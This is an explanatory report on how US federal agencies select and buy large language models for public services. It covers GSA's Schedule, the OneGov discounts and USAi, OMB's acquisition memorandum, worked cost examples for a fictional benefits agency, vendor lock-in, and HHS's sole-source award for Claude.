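# How Government Agencies Choose Which AI Model Powers a Public Service

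## What is being chosen, and who makes the choice?

Government agencies increasingly use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that take in and produce text, to answer questions from the public, summarise documents, draft letters and help officials make decisions. Nearly all agencies buy access to a model rather than build one, either directly from a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, or through a cloud company or reseller. The choice of model affects how good the answers are, what the service costs, where people's data goes and whose usage rules apply. In the United States, the purchase falls under general federal procurement law and AI-specific rules that the White House has issued since 2024.

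Merve Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) reports that federal agencies outside the military and intelligence services had disclosed 2,133 uses of AI by the start of 2025. Hickok thinks the number may have doubled since then. The count includes all kinds of AI. Hickok finds that the public knows little about the LLMs agencies use, or the federal databases they connect to, beyond the models' names.

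### The layers between a model and a citizen

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer has trained on broad data so that many applications can use it. The foundation models in this report are mostly LLMs. Most of a model's abilities and tendencies come from that training, and an agency can do little to change them. The agency takes the finished model, usually a numbered version such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and shapes the service through what it builds around the model.

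The cloud host is the company whose computers run the model, and it may be a different company from the developer. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), agencies can buy Claude models directly from Anthropic, while agencies that build their own tools can reach the same models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, two services that rent out models. Security clearance depends on the combination of model and host. Anthropic lists Claude as cleared for certain Defense Department workloads on Amazon's cloud and mentions no such clearance on Google's.

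The integrator comes next. This is the company or in-house team that connects the model to the agency's documents, databases and sign-in system. The application consists of the part a person sees and the standing instructions, or prompts, that set the model's topics and tone.

Canada's AI Answers service has all of these layers. Canada.ca (2025) describes a "model-independent architecture" in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud in Canada, with separate prompts for ten institutions, including the tax agency and the health department. Over three trials, people asked the service 7,851 questions, and experts evaluated 30% of them. Measured accuracy rose from 94% in the first trial to 96.7% in the third, while the service expanded from two web pages to 112. These percentages measure the whole service, so GPT-4.1 could score lower if another team gave it worse prompts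 or the wrong pages.

An agency can also replace the model and keep the application. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used Claude in its Elsa chatbot until 2026, when it began moving Elsa to Google's Gemini. Answers can also change without a new model. When the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot meant to be a single entrance to federal services, the Associated Press asked it about the 2020 election and got an answer based on official sources. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the site began refusing "political questions" before the launch event ended. Stan does not report what the operators changed, but they more likely added an instruction or filter to the application than replaced the model within a few hours.

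### Who picks the model

Sometimes the agency picks the model itself. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, released a chatbot in October 2026 that answers questions about the federal workforce. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, told FedScoop that the chatbot runs on GPT-5.6 and took about three months to complete (*OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data*, 2026). The model turns each question into a database query, which the application runs on OPM's records and the user can inspect. The article describes in some detail how the chatbot works but includes no reason for choosing GPT-5.6 over a rival.

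Many agencies instead get a model through a large software agreement they already have. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes suppliers offering Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini as an upgrade to existing licences. The terms of the old agreement carry over. An agency would have to reopen the entire deal to get different terms for the AI, so it usually accepts the supplier's defaults.

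Agencies may inherit models in another way, through America.gov. The White House's National Design Studio built the site, the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it, and Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok power it. The executive order behind the site covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year and gives the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) until late December 2026 to tell agencies how to connect, as Stan reports. OPM already plans to integrate its chatbot with the site. A question about federal salaries could then pass through models from more than one developer, chosen by different parts of the government, though OPM has not explained how the connection will work.

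An agency can also buy a finished service and leave the choice of model to the contractor. The contract might specify accuracy, languages and opening hours but not the model, in which case the contractor can choose on cost and may be free to switch later. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the agency or the contractor chose the model. Even the agency may not learn from the vendor's disclosures which model it is using. Hickok criticises OMB's December 2025 memorandum on LLM purchases because it does not explicitly require vendors to disclose the third-party components inside their systems.

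Sometimes nobody makes a recognisable decision. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025), based on interviews with nineteen employees of seven US cities, found that many AI tools never went through a formal competition. Staff bought cheap tools on government purchasing cards, companies donated software, universities brought it in through partnerships, and vendors added AI features to products the city already had, sometimes without telling anyone. City rules differ from federal ones, but these vendor additions closely resemble the licence upgrades that Tillipman describes in federal agencies.

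### Staff assistants, decision tools and public chatbots

The same model can do three quite different jobs in government, and public argument often runs them together.

A staff assistant helps employees with their own work. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, and lists chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis among its needs. If Claude garbles a summary, an employee who knows the subject may notice before anyone outside the department sees it. HHS does not depend on a single developer. *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'* (Will, 2026) reports that, according to Google, the department already uses Google's new product for government services.

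Other tools help officials decide cases. Hickok gives the example of the FDA, which reportedly uses an LLM to support reviews of clinical trial protocols, streamline scientific evaluations and help identify inspection priorities. The FDA named the same tasks when it launched Elsa, a chatbot for employees, in June 2025. Elsa looks much like any staff assistant, but its output can influence which factories get inspected. An agency's general-purpose assistant can also start to inform decisions without a new purchase, as when a caseworker asks it whether a claimant qualifies for support. OMB's label for the most serious uses, high-impact AI, therefore depends on whether the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights, safety or access to services.

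Some agencies also use chatbots that the public talks to directly. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) put one on its "Contact Us" page in August 2026, still in beta testing, to answer common questions about benefits and services. It cannot transfer a veteran to a human, though the department plans to add live support and personalised answers after sign-in. The site warns that responses may be inaccurate, that the chatbot is not for emergencies or medical use, and that people should not type in identifying details. *VA launches AI helpdesk chatbot, with plans for expansion later this year* (Will, 2026) names neither the model nor the vendor. A chatbot like this makes no decisions, but its users may know far less about the rules than a caseworker would, and a veteran who is wrongly told that they don't qualify for a benefit may never apply.

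### How a purchase runs, and who acts

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a government-wide rulebook, and the part an agency uses determines much about the purchase before anyone compares models. According to Tillipman, the most common route for AI is Part 12, which covers commercial products. It starts from the vendor's standard terms and limits how far an agency can go beyond what other customers get. Part 15 gives an agency the most room to negotiate its own terms, but it is slow and involves a lot of procedure, and agencies often avoid it for AI. Some deals fall outside the FAR. In 2025 the Defense Department used "other transactions", flexible agreements for research, prototypes and some production, to make awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, the developer of Grok.

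A competition begins with a solicitation, the document in which the agency describes what it needs and invites offers. The programme office, the team that will run the service, normally drafts the description. The solicitation also lists the evaluation factors the agency will use to judge offers, such as technical quality, past performance and price. In a best-value trade-off, the agency may pay more for an offer that it rates higher. In a lowest-price competition, it sets a minimum standard and takes the cheapest offer that meets it. A lowest-price competition can determine which model powers a chatbot, because a small, cheap model may meet a loosely written standard that doesn't cover hard questions. Only a contracting officer, an official with written authority to bind the government, can sign the contract.

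Agencies often avoid a full new competition by placing a task order, which is an order for services under an existing umbrella contract. GSA negotiates the best-known set of these contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA also arranges government-wide discounts through its OneGov programme and runs USAi, a platform where federal staff can try several developers' models on the same prompt. Ordering through the Schedule saves time, but the agency has little authority to modify the terms GSA negotiated.

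A sole-source award goes to one vendor without open competition, and the agency has to justify it publicly. HHS announced one in October 2026 to keep Claude running while the department prepares a competition among several vendors. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs because it needed to continue its existing Claude deployment. Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice describes fairly general chatbot services and reads like an admission of dependence. The notice's wording seems to support this objection, since several companies sell chat, drafting and summarising, and Claude is the only candidate only if the need is defined as continuing to use Claude. Moving a whole department to another tool for a few months would still cost something, which is a better argument for a short bridge contract.

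A vendor that believes an agency broke the rules can file a bid protest with the agency, Congress's audit body (the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), or the Court of Federal Claims. GAO has 100 days to decide, and a prompt protest there generally puts the contract on hold. The reviewers check whether the agency obeyed the law and followed its own solicitation, but they do not run the models to see which one is better.

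After the contract is signed, a chatbot still needs an authorization to operate before it can go online. This is a senior official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running the system on the agency's behalf. That official can draw on the work of FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services. The agency's chief AI officer, a post that OMB requires, oversees how the agency uses AI and manages its risks, including the annual inventory of uses. OMB writes the memoranda that bind all these officials but ordinarily leaves the choice of product to them. The president can override that choice, as Donald Trump did in early 2026 when he directed agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The FDA began moving Elsa to Gemini after that order.

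### An invented agency and its chatbot

Suppose that a fictional federal agency, the Household Benefits Administration, pays rent and heating support to two million households and wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about who qualifies and how to apply. The programme office decides whether the chatbot will only explain the rules or also look up a person's own claim. It also decides whether to build the application, buy a finished one, switch on a feature in software the agency already licenses, or rely on America.gov. If it builds or buys, it decides whether to name a model or let bidders propose one. The chief AI officer decides whether the use counts as high-impact, which is much more likely if the chatbot will tell people that they are ineligible. The contracting officer chooses between a Schedule order, a new competition and a sole-source award, and agrees with the programme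 office on which evaluation factors to publish and how much weight to give price. A panel of evaluators rates the offers. It may try the models on real questions from claimants, or it may rely on the vendors' documents alone. The contracting officer picks the winner and signs the contract, and a losing bidder decides whether to protest. The security official decides whether the system may run, and the programme office decides whether its answers are good enough for the public. Some months later, the developer announces that it will retire that version of the model, and the agency has to choose again while claimants are using the service.

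## How does a model get into the catalogue agencies buy from?

The Household Benefits Administration would probably look first in the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Agencies buying AI tools outside the Schedule would ordinarily spend months negotiating their own terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT joined the Schedule on 5 August 2025. To join, a vendor must satisfy GSA about its business and prices, but GSA has not described any test the model itself must pass.

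### Joining the Schedule

A vendor first registers in SAM.gov, the government's database of contractors, and then answers a solicitation that GSA keeps open all year. It picks the categories it wants to sell in, such as software licences or cloud services, and sends GSA a price list, its standard commercial terms, and evidence of its finances and past work. A GSA contracting officer checks that the company is fit to hold a federal contract, that its products belong in the category, and that the prices are fair and reasonable. The two sides then negotiate, mostly over the discount and any commercial terms that conflict with federal law. A successful vendor gets a five-year Schedule contract that GSA can extend, and it can add products later. A company without a Schedule contract can sell through a reseller that has one.

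The security requirement applies to the cloud service. GSA's buying guide, *Buy SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the agency's new term for AI), tells agencies that cloud providers must have FedRAMP authorization or be in the process of getting it. A product can therefore go on sale before its security assessment ends. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* describes AI developers still seeking their own authorization around the time their models joined the Schedule, with some reaching agencies through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud in the meantime. Anthropic reports that Claude Enterprise, the version in GSA's current price table, was still going through the process in late October 2026, although the separate Claude for Government already had authorization at the High level.

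When GSA (2025) announced the three listings, Josh Gruenbaum, who then ran its contracting arm, said GSA was "focused on models that prioritize truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias", but the announcement included no score, pass mark or test method. GSA advises agencies in its buying guide to try a product with a small group of users before a large purchase, which leaves the checking to the buyer. The AI contract clause GSA began using in October 2026 adds duties for vendors, but an agency still can't infer from a listing that a model will answer questions about rent support correctly.

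GSA's price table also lists products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government, rather than numbered model versions. A developer can apparently use a new model in a listed product without a new GSA decision. OpenAI promoted its September 2026 agreement partly with GPT-6 Astra, which it had not released when ChatGPT joined the Schedule.

### What a OneGov agreement adds

Agencies that use a OneGov discount normally still order through the Schedule, so the agreement changes the price and some terms of products they could already buy. GSA's *OneGov IT* sets out the steps for a vendor: read GSA's guide to the requirements, confirm that the company is eligible and can maintain a Schedule contract, and submit a spreadsheet of products with a promotional offer. GSA has said it wants to contract directly with software makers, but resellers handled many of the early offers.

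GSA can also remove an offer from the list. Anthropic was not on the list in May 2026, after the president told agencies to stop using the company's products, but was listed again by August.

To order, the Household Benefits Administration would define its need, choose a product and contact the reseller named in GSA's table. It would then follow the ordering rules in subpart 8.4 of the FAR. GSA says OneGov orders are not exempt, so agencies must obtain quotes, document that vendors had a fair opportunity, and follow their own approval thresholds. An agency can also authorize a contractor to order at OneGov prices on its behalf, which could help a company building a chatbot for the agency.

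The low prices may have weakened these rules in practice. Schedule procedures have long let agencies place orders below a certain limit without asking for rival quotes, and that limit rose to $15,000 in October 2025. A $1 order is far below it, even if the order gives thousands of employees a tool they will use daily. Orders priced by use can easily exceed the limit, so the newer agreements may bring back more competition.

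Ask Sage, a competitor that sells an AI platform to government, filed a protest against the cheap offers with the Government Accountability Office on 15 August 2025 (Bell, 2025, *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*). A company that has to cover its costs can hardly compete on price with a developer that charges a dollar.

### Comparing models on USAi

An agency that wants to compare models before buying can use USAi, which GSA launched on 14 August 2025 and at first provided free. The platform opened with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. It did not include Grok, which was later the subject of a dispute over Elon Musk's ties to the government. FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi* quotes a GSA official who described GSA as a "curator of sorts" that decides which models are available, with advice from other agencies and industry and a focus on American models. By September 2025 GSA had added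 Amazon and Microsoft. USAi now lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the developers whose models agencies can connect to their own software.

Before a model appeared on USAi, a GSA team assessed its safety, such as whether it produced hate speech, and then how well it answered questions. The team also tried to make the model fail, a practice called red-teaming. The officials who described these tests gave no pass mark. The tests do not apply to the Schedule, so a vendor could sell a model through that catalogue without going through them.

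Agencies could then compare models on their own work. FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025) quotes David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, as saying that GSA tells users which models have the highest and lowest bias scores. Another official said an agency could define the "best" model by cost, speed, usability or sensitivity to bias. Each agency gets its own copy of the platform, and GSA cannot see the usage data other agencies collect. This protects agencies' information, but it also means that what one benefits office learns about a model's mistakes does not automatically reach another.

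USAi offers model evaluations to agencies inside its management console, but its public site shows none. The public therefore can't use the scores to check whether an agency picked a strong or weak model, and a developer that GSA leaves out can't cite them to argue its case.

USAi stopped being free in September 2026. Agencies now pay GSA a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", meaning they pay for the platform and also cover the cost of the models they use (Will (2026), *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, quoting GSA's site). GSA's price table still doesn't list the amount of the platform fee. In an October talk, Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argued that agencies get good value because GSA handles the buying and testing and spares them months of security paperwork (Bracken (2026), *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*).

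Palmer also described a move from small pilots to "operational use". In 2025 GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, did not expect agencies to rely on USAi in the long term. If they now build services on it, GSA's role as curator becomes more important, because a chatbot that reaches its model through USAi can only use models GSA has let in. (USAi is unrelated to (US)AI, a Maryland software firm that signed its own OneGov contract in October 2026, as Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reports.)

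### From one dollar to payment by use

The first AI offers under OneGov cost almost nothing. In August 2025 agencies could get a year of ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for $1, and Google followed within days with Gemini for $0.47. GSA's list was inconsistent about OpenAI's price, giving it as $1 per user in May 2026 and $1 per agency in August. For a department of 80,000 people, the total would be $80,000 under the first description and $1 under the second.

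OpenAI was the first of the three to change how it charges. Its agreement lasts 27 months (Jamison, 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*), and from October 2026 agencies pay half of OpenAI's normal price per token. A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and developers charge for the tokens a model reads and writes. The agreement has no platform fee or minimum spend, and OpenAI is also waiving a $15 monthly fee per user (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic followed in late October with a 40% discount and no minimum spend (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). State, local and tribal governments can also get both discounts.

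Google has kept its flat price for Gemini. The offer expired on 15 November 2026, and two days later GSA's website showed an extension to 28 February 2027. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) identifies this as the second extension. GSA did not immediately comment on it, and Google declined to comment. Agencies using Gemini therefore have a set price for less than three more months.

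xAI and Perplexity, a search company whose product can run several developers' models, still charge less than a dollar per agency. In August 2026, GSA's *OneGov IT* listed a Microsoft offer that made Copilot free for the first year and included discounts on Microsoft's office software and cloud. The Potomac Officers Club, a contractors' networking group, includes Meta among the companies with OneGov deals, but Meta does not appear in GSA's November price table. Meta's Llama models are free to download, so an agency mainly pays for the computers that run them.

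| Product | First OneGov offer | Change in 2026 | Terms in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency for a year (August 2025) | Extended to 30 September | 50% off tokens until 31 December 2028, no minimum spend | Bell; Will |
| Anthropic, Claude | $1 for a year (August 2025) | $1 per user, extended to the end of October | 40% off tokens until January 2029, no minimum spend | Wilkinson; GSA |
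| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency for a year (August 2025) | Extended to 15 November, then again | $0.47 per agency until 28 February 2027 | Will |
| xAI, Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | None | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 | GSA |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | None | $0.25 per agency until March 2027 | GSA |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Free for the first year | None found | End dates vary by product (August list) | GSA |
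| Meta, Llama | OneGov deal, models free to download | None found | Not in GSA's price table | Potomac Officers Club; GSA |

The two token discounts don't show which company is cheaper. A 40% discount on a low list price can beat a 50% discount on a high one, and some models use many more tokens than others to do the same task.

### What the benefits agency would pay

Suppose the Household Benefits Administration has 4,000 employees and each sends an AI assistant 4,000 requests a year, or about 18 per working day. An average request has 5,000 tokens of input, including attached documents, and 600 tokens of output. Assume list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. These are round numbers for illustration, not any vendor's actual prices. Each employee's use then costs $160 a year before the discount, or $640,000 for the whole staff.

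If 200 of those employees start giving the assistant long tasks, such as checking whole case files, and each use fifty times as many tokens as their other colleagues, the list cost rises to about $2.2 million. This 5% of the staff accounts for nearly three quarters of it.

The public chatbot needs its own cost estimate because the example assumes that the flat offer covers employees' accounts and not a service for the public. The example also assumes a million conversations a year with five questions each. For each question, the model reads 6,000 tokens of instructions, benefit rules and earlier conversation, and writes 400. That costs $200,000 a year at list price. Switching to a model that reasons at length before it answers, writing another 2,000 tokens per question, would raise the cost to $450,000.

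| Yearly cost | Flat fee | Tokens at 40% off | Tokens at 50% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant, even use | $0.47 | $384,000 | $320,000 |
| Staff assistant, 200 heavy users | $0.47 | about $1.32 million | about $1.10 million |
| Public chatbot | Not covered | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Public chatbot, longer reasoning | Not covered | $270,000 | $225,000 |

An agency on the flat fee has no financial reason to care how much its staff use the assistant, and it may reach the end of the offer with little idea what that use is worth. With token pricing, it pays only for what it uses but has trouble setting a budget. Wilkinson cites the analyst firm Gartner, which finds these costs hard to predict because vendors are not open about how they count and bill tokens. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their use regularly.

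Token pricing also gives the agency a reason to choose a weaker model for the chatbot. The basic chatbot costs $100,000 at half price, and a model at a fifth of that price would reduce the cost to $20,000. The saving appears in the agency's accounts straight away, while claimants bear some of the harm from worse answers.

### Can agencies still leave?

Procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman argues in a March 2026 paper, described in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), that the dollar prices make a deal look exciting and safe, while the running costs, dependence on the tool and loss of bargaining power come later. The FAR directs contracting officers to guard against a related practice called "buying-in", which means offering a price below expected cost in the hope of recovering the loss through later changes or overpriced follow-on contracts.

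Tillipman is more concerned about behavioural lock-in from the OneGov deals than technical lock-in. She accepts that the deals may not create much technical lock-in, the usual worry, where data is in a format that only one company's software can read or systems work with only one product. But employees learn how one assistant responds, store projects in it and build their routines around it, and after a year the agency would have to undo all of that to switch. Simply withdrawing a tool may also push staff towards unapproved ones. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported already using AI tools that their organization had not sanctioned.

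Agencies have the most bargaining power before they adopt a product, so Tillipman wants them to settle the later price and their exit rights then. She also proposes limits on pilots, tracking of how dependent an agency has become, and public disclosure of renewal terms. The 2025 offers included few of these measures. Google's reseller told customers they would have to renew at a per-user price, OpenAI's said the price would depend on the number of users, and Anthropic's gave no renewal terms. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which gave about 3.4 million people access. In August, a month before the three main offers were due to end, GSA had still not published a plan for renewing them.

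Vendors also learned what agencies used during that promotional year. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected them to base renewal prices on that usage, which he saw as a move towards transparent pricing. It may well be, but vendors can also tell from the same records which agencies would find it hardest to leave.

GSA mainly argues that one large buyer gets better terms than hundreds of small ones. Agencies used to pay different prices for identical software, and Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's contracting arm, said that buying separately also led to duplication and inconsistent terms. In September 2026 GSA put the savings from its OneGov programme at nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million employees. GSA denies that the programme locks agencies in, saying they can choose among products and still put their orders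 out to competition.

The savings figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It works out at $400 per employee, roughly what a year's business subscription to a chatbot might cost. If GSA counted the full list price for everyone who got access, it included many people whose agencies would never have bought them a subscription. The argument for pooled buying doesn't depend on that figure, because a small benefits agency negotiating alone would be unlikely to get half-price tokens for more than two years with no minimum spend.

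The autumn renewals partly support both sides. Prices rose sharply from a dollar, as Tillipman expected, but Anthropic's discount came only weeks after OpenAI's, which looks like competition. The new agreements also let agencies reduce or stop their use, though it is much less certain that they will. HHS's sole-source award for Claude is a case of the dependence Tillipman describes, while the FDA's move from Claude to Gemini suggests that an agency can switch when it has to.

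Behavioural lock-in is probably a bigger problem for staff assistants than for public chatbots. A claimant who visits the Household Benefits Administration's website twice a year has no habits tied to Claude or ChatGPT and may never learn which one is answering. To switch models, the agency would still have to rewrite its prompts, repeat its tests and perhaps get a new security approval, but it would not have to retrain thousands of people.

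OPM avoids depending on one assistant. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the agency's employees can use ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude, and that more than 70% of them use at least one. Adam Starr, the agency's chief information officer, wants people to move to whichever tool is best as the technology changes, so that vendors have to "compete for our business every day". Four tools at about a dollar each cost OPM almost nothing. With token pricing and no minimum spend, keeping several available can still be cheap if the agency is willing to maintain security approvals and training for each.

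## Do written selection criteria exist, and do agencies apply them?

Federal agencies have detailed written instructions for buying AI, but very little on how to choose between models. The main instructions are in OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memorandum M-25-22, which replaced M-24-18 partly to make buying faster. When the White House (2025) announced the policy, Greg Barbaccia blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for the government's slow adoption of AI.

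The memorandum applies to solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025 and to older contracts renewed or extended after that date. Agencies that accepted the dollar offers in August 2025 did so before these rules took effect. OMB exempts national security systems, AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work, and common commercial products with AI inside them. A word processor that suggests spellings is exempt, though probably not if staff use it mainly for its AI. An assistant added as an upgrade to an office software licence might or might not be exempt.

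### What OMB requires and what it only advises

OMB separates what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do, and it often softens a "must" with a phrase such as "when practicable". The main duties, in the order of a purchase, are these:

| Stage | Mandatory | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying requirements | List foreseeable uses and risks; judge early, as far as practicable, whether any use is high-impact | Use a team from several specialisms |
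| Market research | If considering performance incentives, check that the metrics fit the agency's goals | Look widely, including at new companies; see products work in realistic conditions; define the need by results |
| Solicitation | Disclose likely high-impact uses when practicable, and the documents vendors must supply for them; include terms on intellectual property and government data | Ask for portable data and models, clear licences and transparent prices |
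| Evaluation | Test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" | Consider a test environment on the agency's own network; look for new risks |
| Award | Include terms on data, privacy, lock-in, high-impact safeguards and continuing tests | Set standards that new versions must meet; require notice of new features |
| Running the contract | Authorize the system before use; oversee its performance and risks | Review its value periodically; decide what would end its use |
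| Closeout | No separate duty | Settle data formats, continued access and transfers with the vendor |

In the first stage, the Household Benefits Administration would bring together staff who understand purchasing, security, privacy, law and benefits. Before doing market research, they would decide whether the chatbot was likely to be high-impact, so they would know what to ask vendors. A chatbot that tells people they are ineligible needs far more documentation than one that gives office opening hours.

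OMB "strongly" encourages performance-based buying, in which the agency describes the result it wants and bidders propose how to achieve it. For example, the Household Benefits Administration could ask for a service that answers 95% of claimants' questions correctly in English and Spanish, rather than a chatbot that runs on GPT-5.6. Bidders could then offer different models. The agency would also write a quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets out how it will check the work after signing the contract, and it could pay more for better results. This approach depends on the agency having a good way to decide which answers are correct, and test questions hard enough that a weak model won't also reach 95%.

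OMB suggests several practices that agencies could use as evaluation criteria in a solicitation, including well-defined software interfaces, good documentation of how the vendor developed its product, open-source licences and uniform public prices. It also favours vendors that avoid minimum spending requirements and exclusive discounts that push an agency to spend everything with one company. None of these practices concerns the quality of a model's answers. The dollar offers of 2025 fit the list poorly, because a nearly free product gives an agency little reason to pay for a second one. The token agreements of 2026 fit it better because they have no minimum spend.

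OMB's testing provision comes closest to requiring agencies to compare models, but it doesn't specify how many questions to ask, what score is good enough, or whether every bidder should take the same test. It also doesn't ask agencies that skip testing to record why it was impracticable.

The contract terms are firmer. OMB requires agencies to permanently bar vendors from using non-public government inputs, or the outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Contracts must also address vendor lock-in, for example by making data portable or giving the agency rights to code and models that the vendor produces under the contract. The Household Benefits Administration could secure the right to take a chatbot's prompts, documents and conversation records with it when it changes vendors, but it would be unlikely to get the developer's model.

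Agencies must also keep the right to test the product after they buy it. For an independent evaluation, an agency must use data it defines itself, which should resemble real use and be unavailable to the vendor. A vendor that knew the test questions could tune its product to answer them without improving its performance in real use. OMB lets vendors run the tests in some cases, but the agency must oversee them closely and demand results detailed enough for someone to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

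OMB only encourages agencies to make a vendor show that a new version meets performance standards before releasing it, or return to the old one if it fails. This advice would be more useful as a rule, because LLM developers replace their models often, and the service may soon stop using the model that the agency evaluated at the time of purchase.

### What the agency still has to decide

M-25-22 contains no scoring scheme, no minimum level of performance and no rule for choosing between two models that seem adequate. Procurement law does require the solicitation in a formal competition to state the relative importance of the evaluation factors. In one request for quotations that GAO reviewed in a bid protest, the factors were corporate experience, an oral presentation and a written description of the proposed solution. The three counted equally, and together they were significantly more important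 than price. A company could do well on factors like these without anyone testing its model's answers.

Suppose the Household Benefits Administration receives two offers for its public chatbot, which handles five million questions a year. The stronger model answers 96% of test questions correctly and costs $100,000 a year, while the cheaper one answers 92% correctly and costs $20,000. If real questions are like the test, the stronger model will give 200,000 wrong answers a year and the cheaper one 400,000. The agency would therefore pay an extra 40 cents for each wrong answer the stronger model avoids.

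The cheaper model wins if the agency accepts the lowest price from any bidder above 90%. If the minimum is 95%, only the stronger model qualifies. In a best-value trade-off, the result depends on whether evaluators think 40 cents is worth paying to avoid misleading a claimant. All three approaches are consistent with M-25-22.

There is a reasonable case for leaving this decision to agencies. Models improve within months, and a pass mark set in April 2025 would probably be too low for many products on sale in late 2026. Agencies' uses also differ, and a mistake about heating support does more harm than a clumsy meeting summary. But OMB could have left the number to each agency and still required it to set and publish a minimum before it saw the offers. Publishing the minimum in the solicitation would make it enforceable, because a losing bidder can protest when an agency ignores its own stated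 criteria. A protest based on the memorandum alone would probably be much harder to win.

The preference for American AI is also open to interpretation. OMB says US policy is to "buy American" and to maximise the use of AI developed and produced in the United States, as far as the law allows. But OMB sets no price advantage for American products and does not define what makes a model American. Under the older Buy American rules for goods, agencies add a fixed percentage to a foreign offer's price when they compare bids, so a bidder can work out what the preference is worth. An agency buying AI has to decide for itself how much weight to give the preference, and whether an American company's service qualifies if it runs on a foreign developer's model.

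In December 2025, OMB added government-wide requirements for LLM behaviour when it told agencies how to apply the Unbiased AI Principles, which call for truthful answers to factual questions and for ideological neutrality. The Department of Energy (2026) has since instructed its buyers to include the OMB memorandum's requirements in solicitations, evaluations and awards when AI is a predominant function of the purchase. However, the principles set no minimum score for accuracy on benefit rules.

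### HHS plans a comparison, then a sole-source award

On 8 June 2026, HHS asked companies to comment on a plan to compare several vendors' models in pilots with "power users", employees who need more than basic chat and summarising. HHS's *Request for Information* gave them two days to reply. According to Nextgov's *HHS issues call for AI to support its 'power users'* (2026), the department wanted "operational evidence that cannot be obtained from paper market research alone". It planned to study how these employees used advanced models, which controls they needed and what further security or privacy work a wider launch would require.

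The solicitation followed later that month, with proposals due on 2 July. Washington Technology's *HHS to pit AI vendors against each other in parallel pilots* (2026) describes fixed-price pilots of up to 1,000 users each, with an option to expand to 10,000. HHS wanted new models as soon as commercial customers got them and required vendors to disclose any delay, its cause and when they would fix it. The department also asked for a common unit of AI consumption to compare usage across vendors.

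This plan closely follows OMB's advice on market research and would let HHS see how products perform when employees use them. But the department would still have to decide how much accuracy, ease of use and price should count. HHS left evaluation criteria out of its June draft, saying that the final solicitation might include them. Washington Technology's report on the final solicitation lists what vendors had to provide but gives no evaluation factors or weights. Public examples of LLM solicitations that state their weights are hard to find, so there is little evidence of how agencies balance model quality against price.

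The pilots also had a possible conflict of interest. According to a summary of HHS's draft on the contracts website HigherGov, the contractor's tasks included making final recommendations for the larger purchase that HHS expected to make next. A vendor would then be advising HHS on a competition the vendor hoped to win. Parallel pilots would let HHS compare the vendors' advice, but all of them would benefit if HHS bought more AI.

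On 19 October, HHS announced on SAM.gov that it planned to keep Claude in the meantime without a competition, through "a limited continuity of services award". FedScoop reports that the department needed chat, drafting, summarisation, data-analysis workflows, access to applications and administrative controls. HHS argued that only Claude could meet the need because "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

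Federal law allows an agency to make this kind of argument for staying with its supplier of highly specialised services if switching would cause unacceptable delay or duplicate substantial costs that competition is unlikely to recover. Jessica Tillipman's objection that HHS described fairly general chatbot services is therefore important. HHS would have a stronger case if it had connected Claude to its own applications in ways that another vendor could not quickly reproduce, but the reported parts of the notice include no such details.

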